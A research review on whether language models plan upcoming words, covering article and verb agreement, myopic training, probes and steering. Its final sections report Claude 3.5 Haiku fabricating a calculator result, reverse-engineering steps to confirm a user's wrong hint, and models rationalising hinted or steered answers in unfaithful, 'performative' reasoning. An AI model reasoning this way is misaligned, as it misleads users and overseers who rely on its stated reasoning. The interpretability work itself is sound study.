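The word "apple" was already in that prompt. Hanna and Ameisen instead described 458 professions and objects without naming them. The names of 353 take "a" and the other 105 take "an". Each prompt began with a completed example, such as one about a biologist, to show the model what kind of answer to give. They also wrote two similar tasks, one on English verbs and one on Spanish articles, and tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

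| Task | Example | Expected continuation | Results on the less common form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 0.6B and 1.7B never write "an"; 4B and 8B do better; 14B is right over 80% of the time |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 0.6B and 1.7B fail; 4B is just below chance; 8B and larger are always right |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo | "la" improves with size but never exceeds 60% |

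Some of the wrong articles may not have been mistakes, since a model that wrote "a" might have continued with "bookkeeper". When given the correct article, the larger models wrote the expected noun more than 80% of the time. With the wrong article, even the best models did so only 30% to 40% of the time. The is/are task avoids the problem of valid alternatives because each subtraction has only one answer.

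In the attribution graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at "is", before the article. They promote features for words beginning with "acc", which promote features for "an". The "accountant" features seem to represent the word in general, whether or not the model is about to write it.

To test this path, the researchers looked for features that were active at "is" and closely associated with the expected noun. They set these features to zero when a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied the features' activity by five when it had chosen the wrong one. When "an" was correct, removing the features made it less likely, and strengthening them made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct. Removing randomly chosen features sometimes worsened the choice of article, but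 strengthening them did not improve it.

The path from the "accountant" features through later features, such as those for "an", seems to matter for choosing the article. A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words happen to have similar directions in the model's output. Together with a general mechanism that promotes both articles, this direct effect would be enough to produce the right one. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all the other features frozen, which left only the direct effect. Removing the "accountant" features now did less damage, and strengthening them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

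The researchers also activated the noun features in the middle of simple stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is further evidence that the noun features do not promote an article by themselves, and it suggests that the path from noun to article depends on the context.

The Spanish results were much weaker. The researchers found few features for the coming noun, and changing them had little effect. The features they found responded to the noun in English, where it has no grammatical gender. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 may not be good enough at Spanish.

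Chinese, which Qwen3 handles well, gave better results. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the right measure word depends on the noun. In a test with ten sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one upcoming noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. The direct effect alone was about half as large, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

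### Why the effects appear mainly for "an"

Far more English nouns take "a" than "an", so a model with no information about the noun should prefer "a". For example, it might start at 90% for "a" and 10% for "an", and information about the noun might multiply the odds of the correct article by 20. For "accountant", the odds of "an" would go from 1:9 to 20:9, raising its probability from 10% to 69%. For "biologist", the odds of "a" would go from 9:1 to 180:1, raising its probability from 90% to 99.4%. The same information adds 59 percentage points for "accountant" and about 9 for "biologist", and it changes the model's preferred article only for "accountant".

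A weak effect on "a" is therefore poor evidence that the model has not planned a noun. Hanna and Ameisen found roughly as many noun features when the answer took "a" as when it took "an".

But the difference may be more than arithmetic, because the models may write "a" by default and use the noun mainly to switch to "an". When a model correctly chose "an", more of the influence in the attribution graph passed through the noun features than when it failed. For "a", the pattern was weaker and reversed. The noun features carried only a small share of the influence in either case, which the researchers attribute to the many other features that establish the need for an article.

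### One stored phrase or two words

A sceptic could object that the model stores "an accountant" as a single long word that spans several tokens. The model would then write "an" as the start of that word, without having to work back from the noun to the article.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is a much less plausible explanation. In those graphs, features for "1" promote features for "is". Removing or strengthening the "1" features has much the same effect on "is" as doing so to the noun features has on "an".

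This is a good reply, but the verb depends only on whether the answer is one or more than one. A model could work out that the answer is singular without representing the number itself. Where features for "1" appear, they are evidence that the model does represent the number. Features for larger numbers were rarer, and the researchers could not tell whether the models lacked them or the transcoders missed them.

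The experiment with supplied articles is also evidence against the idea that models recall the article and noun as one stored phrase. When given the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun in up to 40% of cases, producing phrases like "a accountant". They can evidently choose the noun separately from its article.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models with one to three billion parameters. They trained a classifier to tell from a token's vector whether the word begins with a vowel sound, using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". When tested on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", it got 129 of 132 right across the three models. The vectors therefore contain information about sound as well as spelling.

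Kim and Lee then made up 500 vectors for an unused token and put that token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...". When the models translated the sentence into English, changing the vector along the direction for vowel sounds moved their preference from "a" to "an". The models could not have stored a phrase containing this word, because the word did not exist. This shows that models can derive an article from a noun's sound, but it doesn't show whether they choose the noun in advance, because the word was already in the prompt.

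### Predicting the noun in smaller models

Kim and Lee tested that separately, using Wikipedia passages. They trained a linear map to predict a model's activity at the article from its activity one token earlier. In late layers, the correct word after the article was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen positions. They then used the map in reverse to find a direction for vowel sounds at the position before the article. Changing the activity along this direction switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layer.

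Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the word after it. Their results therefore describe how small models succeed, but give little evidence of how often they do. This means the results need not conflict with the finding that the smallest Qwen3 models always write "a".

The steering result is also less conclusive than it looks. In the training passages, the word after "an" always began with a vowel sound, so the map could have predicted that sound partly from the model's choice of article. If so, the direction Kim and Lee changed would include the choice of "an", and changing that direction would switch the article without involving the noun. They acknowledge that their method does not identify the model's exact computations.

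### Why small models write "there are 1 dog"

Small models fail the is/are task even though they can do the arithmetic. Every Qwen3 model gave the correct number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, and the small models nearly always did so even when the supplied verb was wrong, as in "there are 1 dog".

This shows that the models can find the number once the verb is there. They may not have found it earlier, because they don't need it until then. To choose the right verb, a model has to do the subtraction one token sooner and use the result within the same forward pass.

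The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters had the opposite problem. When given the wrong verb, they got the number right much less often, and after "is" they tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was. They seem to give more weight than the small models do to making the number agree with the verb, even when that makes the arithmetic wrong.

In the a/an task, the two smallest models had very few active noun features before the article. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they correctly chose "an" but noticeably fewer when they failed, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. Strengthening these features helped the mid-sized models, so they probably have a working path from noun to article but often fail to activate the noun strongly enough.

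Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after simpler ways to reduce their errors stop helping. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. A model that predicts "are" instead of "is" is penalised for that token, but the training text then supplies "is", so the mistake does not make the next word harder to predict. Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output have to continue from their mistakes, so this kind of training may encourage planning more.

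### Changing the answer at the question

Maar and colleagues tested whether steering at the end of a question changes both the answer and its article. They chose ten pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggested one noun or the other. They made steering vectors the same way as for rhymes, using 13 questions for each noun. They then added the vectors at a single token at or next to the end of a new question, before the model began to answer.

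In all 23 models, steering made the target noun more common and shifted the articles to match. It worked fairly well on neutral questions, such as which large mammal is endangered. On questions that clearly pointed to the other noun, steering produced the target far less often than a question asking for the target did. Maar and colleagues suggest that information about the answer is spread over several positions and layers, so steering at one of them changes only part of it.

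The change in articles is only indirect evidence of planning. A vector that turns "elephant" into "whale" may also contain the difference between "an" and "a". It could change the article first, and the model would then avoid "elephant" because "a elephant" is ungrammatical. Maar and colleagues counted articles and nouns separately, so their results cannot rule this out.

A smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B addresses the problem. In one question, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the model had to continue from "Now there". Steering towards "1" made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". So the steering must have changed the number in some way other than through the verb.

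That result may depend heavily on one question. Across the ten test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. If the question about keys was one of the ten, it accounts for nearly all of the effect on the verb. When the correct answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3. The model may therefore represent singular and plural partly separately from the number.

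Successful steering may not show that the model had chosen its answer by the end of the question. Steering could instead change how the model interprets the question, and the model could then work out the answer just before writing the article. In that case, the noun would still influence the article, but the model would be planning only one word ahead.

### Planning and improvising in code

In the studies of articles and verbs, the researchers chose in advance which later word to look for. Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that would work on any text, and they applied theirs to Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders. Like transcoders, these provide readable features, but they reconstruct a layer's output from that output itself.

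The researchers first find a set of features that accounts for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token, which leaves 20,000 to 30,000 candidates. They keep the features whose output direction strongly promotes a word that the model writes later, and group those that share a layer and position and promote the same word. Then they suppress each group and count it as planning if the later word disappears and the words leading up to it change. If a feature affects the later word only immediately before the model writes it, they call this improvisation.

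Given the couplet about the carrot, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test for planning. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. There, the model seems to have combined information about the sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it".

The researchers then applied the method to 60 short Python programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma had solved. They could classify the model's behaviour on only 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation.

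One of the clearest cases of planning comes from code and resembles writing "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Asked to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, the model began with "digits" because it was about to write "digits.sort()". A feature for "sort" was already active at the preceding tab. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with "max_num =" instead and never sorted the digits. In another task, the model wrote a comma after the name of a list because it was going to specify how to sort the list. Suppressing a feature for the "1" in that specification made the model close the bracket instead.

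A third case, in which the model had to find a tetrahedral number, is doubtful. The model used the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But the model had not yet read what it was supposed to find, so it could not have planned the formula there. Suppressing the feature did lead to a wrong solution, which suggests that the test can give a positive result when suppression only disrupts how the model reads the prompt, without removing a plan.

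On the same 24 tasks, the base version of Gemma, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had fallen at random, the chance of all six being planning tasks would have been about 1.3%. But the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

The base model showed signs of planning, but sometimes towards the wrong word. In the task about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists, mainly by helping the model choose the right target.

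Instruction tuning had mixed effects in the other studies. Maar and colleagues found that steering on neutral questions worked better in instruction-tuned models. Hanna and Ameisen found that these models were much better than base models at choosing "is" but slightly worse at choosing "an". They suggest the difference comes from the training data, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics, while the sentences about professions look more like ordinary text.

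## How far ahead models look in ordinary text

A model has to prepare for a later word when it writes a rhyme or chooses between "a" and "an". In most prose, a sentence can end in many ways, and the model can usually choose each word when it gets there. Researchers have tested whether models prepare anyway by changing how the models are trained and by measuring how much of the later text can be predicted from their earlier activity. The results suggest that models prepare to some extent in ordinary text, but that much of what looks like foresight is a by-product of predicting the next token.

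### Training without a signal from later tokens

Wu and colleagues measured how much models pre-cache, which means computing something now only because it will help later. They trained models so that errors on later tokens did not adjust the computation at earlier ones. If the useful early information is only breadcrumbs, meaning by-products of predicting the next token, this change should do little harm.

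Ordinary training changes a model's parameters in proportion to

−Σ ∂loss(j)/∂θ(i), summed over all i ≤ j.

Here loss(j) is the prediction error at position j, and θ(i) is the parameters as used at position i. (The parameters are the same at every position, but the sum counts their effect at each one separately.) The terms with i = j train the model to predict the next token at each position, and those with i < j train it to compute information at earlier positions that helps with later predictions. Myopic training drops the terms with i < j. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones and use their information, but the model is no longer trained to make that information useful for later predictions.

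Myopic training ruined performance on the artificial task with the sines but did much less harm on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct token), was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. A third model, which could see only the current token, had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training therefore preserved about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text.

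The myopic model did slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, and worse later. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models rely mostly on breadcrumbs.

Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. The true gap may be larger, because the models had ordinary training before the experiment and may have kept some pre-cached features through the fairly short myopic training. Even the largest model was small by current standards, so these 2024 results are a poor guide to how much today's best models pre-cache.

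Wu and colleagues also trained models to multiply numbers padded with zeros. Longer padding helped the ordinary model, apparently because it used the extra positions for calculation that it didn't need for predicting the next zero. Longer padding hurt the myopic model, whose accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5% when the researchers increased the padded length from five digits to ten.

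### Which features serve later tokens

A 2026 study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, repeated myopic training with tiny models that learned to write simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than in GPT-2, although the models and texts were too different for a direct comparison. Probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in the myopic and ordinary models. The only feature that clearly depended on the signal from later tokens was a word's position in the story. Models therefore seem not to need pre-caching for simple grammar, though they may need it to write a coherent story.

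The same researchers describe a third way for useful information to appear early, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that helps predict the next token at some positions may also run at others, where it is of no immediate use. Even under myopic training, a later token can then benefit from information that the model computed neither for that token nor for the next one.

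Their test on Gemma 2 used the version with two billion parameters. For each feature, they found tokens where it was active, removed it there, and calculated

Q = total change in the predictions of later tokens / change in the prediction of the next token.

A high Q suggests that the feature mainly serves later positions. The researchers then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one, and checked which features pointed in the directions that the map used most. Features with a high Q aligned with those directions less than other features did. The researchers consider this strong evidence that future tokens can be predicted from a model's activity because of breadcrumbs, not implicit planning.

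This casts more doubt on probes than on planning. The correlation covers all the features, so it could easily miss a few that represent planned words. Many of the features with extreme values of Q related to code or formal structure. A feature that tracks an open bracket, for instance, might affect many later tokens without indicating what they will be.

### Predicting the eighth token

Ma and Rui measured how quickly such predictions get worse with distance, as a control for their rhyme probes. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They then trained probes to predict the token each model would write a given number of positions ahead, and counted a prediction as correct if the token the model wrote was among the probe's top five.

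The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, they did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only each token's overall frequency. The rhyme words in the couplets were also about eight tokens away on average, but the probes at the newline predicted them far better. The models therefore seem to represent a distant word more clearly when the text restricts what that word can be.

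The test is probably not very sensitive, however. The probes were trained on only 1,000 passages and had to choose from more than 100,000 possible tokens. A passage's topic should make some words more likely even eight tokens later, so a probe that predicts no better than word frequency is probably missing that information. The result therefore shows that the exact word is hard for a probe to read eight tokens ahead, but the model may still represent something vaguer about the text to come.

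### How the horizon depends on the task

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks that require different amounts of foresight. They trained small models, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3, on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through a graph. To avoid the problems of probes, they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

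I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))], summed over all pairs of values a and b.

Suppose A is equally often 1 or 2, and B is equally often X or Y. If 1 always occurs with X and 2 with Y, knowing A tells you B, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If these pairings hold 80% of the time, it is about 0.28 bits. If A and B are unrelated, it is 0.

A model's activity has too many possible values for this calculation, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained another network to compress it into one of a limited number of codes. One code summarised the model's activity over the whole prompt in all layers but the last, and another summarised its last-layer activity just before it wrote a particular token. The mutual information between the two codes measures how closely the model's later state depends on its processing of the prompt.

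In the grammar task, the model had to continue a sentence according to fixed rules, most of which concern nearby tokens. The mutual information was highest for the first token the model wrote and had fallen to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later.

In the path-finding task, the prompt listed the connections of a graph in random order, and the model had to find a path from node 1 to node 2. If the list connects 1 to 17, 17 to 13 and 13 to 2, "1 17 13 2" is a correct answer. The mutual information stayed high along the path. On paths of this length, it was even higher for the second intermediate node (13) than for the first (17). Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

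Part of the contrast has a simpler explanation. The correct path depends entirely on the graph in the prompt, so the model's state would depend on the prompt even if the model worked out each node only on reaching it. In the grammar task, many continuations are valid, and each token the model writes further determines what can follow, so the prompt's influence fades. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within each task.

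Their second experiment partly avoids this problem. Every graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When the model wrote one correct path, its activity over the prompt had more mutual information with the other correct path than with the decoy. For the model with ordinary training, the ratio of the first quantity to the second was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on longer ones. That model solved 92% of the problems with short paths but only 60% of those with longer ones. The decoy was in the same graph, so merely storing the graph would not obviously favour the other correct path.

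That still does not show that the model considered the second path before choosing the first. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) argues that a probe may recover an unchosen path from the prompt, or by elimination once it has identified the chosen one. In Sion's test on a different set of artificial problems, a probe identified the unchosen path in 2.0% of 293 paired cases, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice identified it in 19.5%. A follow-up kept several of these cues fixed while changing which unchosen path continued. The probe was then right 52.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked this information, since the probe may have missed it.

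### Reading the whole answer from the prompt

Dong and colleagues claim the longest planning horizon. They argue that a model plans some traits of its whole response as soon as it has read the prompt. Their probes predicted the length of a reply, the animal in a story, the option the model would finally choose, the number of steps in a solution, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts.

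Probes trained on one collection of maths problems or stories also worked, though less accurately, on another, which suggests that they had not just learned the quirks of one set of prompts. Within each model family, predictions were better for larger models. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the reply and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this pattern as an initial plan, then a period of local word-by-word writing, and a final stage in which the text itself makes the outcome clearer.

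The fall in the middle could also arise because the probes were trained on activity at the end of the prompt, and the model may represent the same information differently once it is writing. One would expect the rise towards the end with or without a plan, because by then most of the reply has been written.

A more basic problem is that Dong and colleagues count any non-trivial prediction from the prompt as response planning. They studied replies in which the software always chose the most likely token, so the prompt completely determined the reply, and any trait of the reply was in principle predictable from it. For example, a question about the importance of the oceans invites a longer answer than a request for a capital city. A probe that predicts a wrong answer may only be detecting that the question is hard, and it would be odd to say that the model planned to get it wrong.

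Others have since drawn the same inference. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow length instructions, takes a strong correlation between activity at the first token of a reply and the reply's final length as a sign that the model has "implicitly decided on the response length". But if the prompt asks for a certain length, a probe could succeed just by detecting the requested length.

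Hanna and Ameisen's patching experiment seldom produced the other prompt's animal, which is stronger evidence against the planning claim than it may seem. They replaced the activity at every layer, so the reply was certain to begin with the first token of the other prompt's reply. Even so, the animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases. The effect was larger in Llama-3-8B, the only one of their models also studied by Dong and colleagues, who may therefore have found a little more than a correlation there.

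They also point out that the stories gave the model little reason to plan. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage where a family is polishing a car. Many other animals could be small and curious, so the model could write everything before "fox" without having chosen the animal. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information their probes found influences the reply.

Randomly sampling many replies to the same prompt shows more directly what a model's activity at the end of the prompt can contain. Suppose a model gets the same prompt 100 times and writes about a fox 60 times and a rabbit 40 times. Its activity at the end of the prompt is the same every time, so it can contain only the odds of each animal, not the choice between them. A probe trained on the most likely replies could still predict "fox" and score well. Dong and colleagues suggest training probes to predict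 such odds, but left this to future work. If nearly all the samples featured a fox, that would be better evidence of an early choice, although the prompt might just make a fox the obvious animal at the point where the model needs one.

### Comparing the model with a reader

A useful control is to measure how well someone could predict the rest of a text from only the part already written. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this control on 2,000 stories by four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters, which were told only to write a long story. Another model divided the stories into 23,355 main events and recorded whether each involved a change within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. People checked a sample of these labels and mostly agreed with them.

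At the end of each event, the researchers used probes to predict the types of later events. For at least the next four events, the probes beat a baseline that used only how common each type was. The stories averaged about 12 events, so this is a far longer horizon than eight tokens.

They then trained similar predictors on numerical summaries of the text so far, produced by a separate model. For the next event, the probes were better than both of the main text predictors, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. From the second event onwards, they had no reliable advantage. If two friends in a story have quarrelled, a reconciliation becomes more likely, and a reader can predict that from the text as well as the model can. The probes' ability to predict later events may therefore reflect what the story has already established. Their advantage for the next event is better evidence that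 the model's activity contains information about its own continuation, though a stronger text predictor might reduce that advantage.

Jung and colleagues also steered one of the models, OLMo-3.1-32B, along the direction that predicted changes between characters. At a fairly high strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way cut it by 24. In Gemma 4, where the probe worked about as well, steering either way reduced the share and often ruined the text. They steered OLMo at every token from the end of the prompt onwards, so the steering could have changed what the model tended to write at each moment without altering any plan for the next event.

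## Answers fixed before the reasoning is written

Arithmetic allows a clearer test of planning than a story, where a good guess based on the text so far can look much like a plan. Each step of a calculation should follow from the ones before it. If a step depends on the final answer instead, the model has worked backwards.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku fixed its answer before writing its reasoning when a user suggested an answer to a problem the model could not solve. They compared this case with two similar problems. The model wrote an "8" at the crucial step in all three, but the attribution graphs show a different reason each time.

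### Three ways to arrive at an 8

One user asked for floor(5 × √0.64), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and said they had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and correctly confirmed the answer of 4. The written square-root step matches the computation in the graph, where features for "64" and for taking a square root promote features for "the square root of 64 is 8", which promote "say 8".

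The next problem was floor(5 × cos(23423)), with no suggested answer. Claude had no calculator and could not work out this cosine directly, but it wrote "Using a calculator", gave the value as −0.8939 and ended with −5. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true. They can't rule out a computation that the graph doesn't show, and a guess could still be informed, since the cosine of a random large number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

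The third prompt repeated the cosine problem, but the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude noted that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, that multiplying it by 5 gives a number between −5 and 5, and that floor rounds down. It then wrote that cos(23423) is about 0.8 and that 5 times this is about 4, and told the user that 4 was right.

### Working back from the user's 4

The graph for the "8" in this last reply starts from the user's "4". It also contains features for "5", which draw on the question and on the phrase "Multiplying this by 5" that Claude had already written. These lead to features for dividing by 5 and for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promote "say 8". In effect, the model solved

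5 × x = 4, so x = 4 / 5 = 0.8,

and presented x as the cosine.

To test this, the researchers suppressed each of the five groups of features in turn, setting them to minus five times their original activation. The probability of "8" was 67% before suppression. Each suppression made another digit the most likely: 4 in three tests (at 80% to 97%), 9 in one and 3 in one. One would expect a 4 if the user's number reached the output without the division, though the tests don't establish that this happened.

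Changing the hint gives more direct evidence. When the user claimed to have got 1, 2 or 3, Claude gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 and confirmed the user's answer each time. The answer 3 is correct, but Claude still reached it through a false cosine. In the square-root problem, Claude wrote 0.8 and ended with 4 whatever the hint, although with a hint of 3 it first conceded that its original calculation had been wrong.

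### A longer plan with a borrowed goal

Here the model plans backward over a longer stretch of text than in the couplet, where the planned rhyme shaped words in a single line. The user's proposed answer shapes a number in the fourth step of the working so that the fifth and sixth steps lead to that answer.

It is less impressive in another respect, because Claude came up with "rabbit" itself but took the 4 from the user. Nainani and colleagues would not count it as planning, since their test excludes words that already appear in the prompt. The later steps also need no separate plan, because multiplication gives 4 once the model has written 0.8. The experiments do show that the model chose 0.8 to fit a result it had not yet reached in its working.

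The graph does not show why the model attended to the hint, because the method holds attention fixed. The square-root problem also included the user's 4, but the model computed the root anyway. An obvious explanation is that the model falls back on the hint when it can't do the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for sycophancy or for using hints may play a part, but they did not find any in the graph. They also chose an artificial problem and had a clear idea of what they would find, so the case is weak evidence of how often models reason this way.

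### Predicting whether a hint will work

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) is a larger study of hints. The researchers gave three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt, or an answer the researchers had placed in the model's earlier reply. They then looked at cases where the written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

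Probes on the models' activity before the first word of reasoning predicted whether a model would switch to the suggested answer. They did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading all the reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

The early probes may be detecting a model's uncertainty about its own answer rather than a decision. Hints swayed the models more on commonsense questions than on algebra, so a probe could do well by detecting uncertainty alone. At the start and end of the reasoning, other probes could identify the option the hint had suggested, but they could hardly do so in the middle. At the end they were right more than 86% of the time for two of the models, even when the model had not followed the hint. So a model can represent the suggested answer just before it gives a different one.

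*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, still follows hints quite often.

### Questions the model can answer straight away

A model may have an answer before it starts to reason, even without a hint. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:".

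The table gives their results for the largest model, Gemma-2-9B. The last column is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Question | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe before reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
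| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probes were worse at predicting the answer before the reasoning was written when the reasoning helped more. On the logic questions, the probes for the four smaller models scored only 0.69 to 0.78.

Large reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before they answer, show a similar split. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion) on MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to find the model's final answer in three ways: with a probe, by cutting the reasoning short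 and making the model answer, and by asking another language model to infer it from the text so far.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in option B barely changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

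On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the average difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text-reading model's. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, so on the science questions the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science.

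These probes pooled activity from all the tokens so far. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so the answer, unlike the rhyme in the couplet, was not represented at one fixed place in the text.

### Questions that need the reasoning

Some problems are very hard for a model to solve without writing out the steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on their 12 tasks. One task was to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probes' accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, while the model counted, and passed 90% only once it had counted the last digit. For simpler questions, they found an early signal, which they describe as a rough impression of the answer rather than a precise plan.

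Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only problems where reasoning made a difference. They discarded those the model got right without reasoning and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. For the remaining problems, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer.

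The models' confidence in their final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Before the jump, the models were often somewhat confident in a different answer that they later dropped, so much of the early reasoning helped determine the final answer.

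*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a more gradual process. The model already had the right answer after one step in fewer than 5% of the trials that ended correctly, and accuracy then rose over the later steps. The two findings are compatible, because an average over many trials rises smoothly even if each trial jumps at a different point.

To test whether the sentences after the jump affect the answer, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the jump and removed the reasoning after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they left the reasoning up to the jump intact and changed 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95%. They conclude that the later reasoning has little to no effect on the answer. That seems too strong, since changing half of the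 later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs. The jump may also be the sentence in which the model finishes the calculation. If so, the reasoning up to that point produced the answer and the later reasoning checked it.

### An answer that can still change

A model can still change its answer after a probe has predicted it almost perfectly before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, where the probes scored at least 0.988, every model changed its answer more than half the time. The models had an answer before their own reasoning and did not need that reasoning to reach it, but they abandoned it when the replacement text implied another. DeepSeek-R1 once changed its answer without any change to its reasoning by the researchers. On a question about Python, the probe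 predicted an answer that was right for Python 2 until the 38th step, where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

The directions these probes find can affect the answer. When Cox and colleagues used them to steer models towards the opposite answer, the answer often flipped, and more often than with random directions of the same size. The models also invented reasons for the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers steered at every token of the reasoning, so the flips may not reflect a change in an earlier decision, as with the OLMo stories. In a reasoning model, the steering had little effect.

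Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report similar results for reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. Probes could predict the decision, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model's reasoning often justified the new decision.

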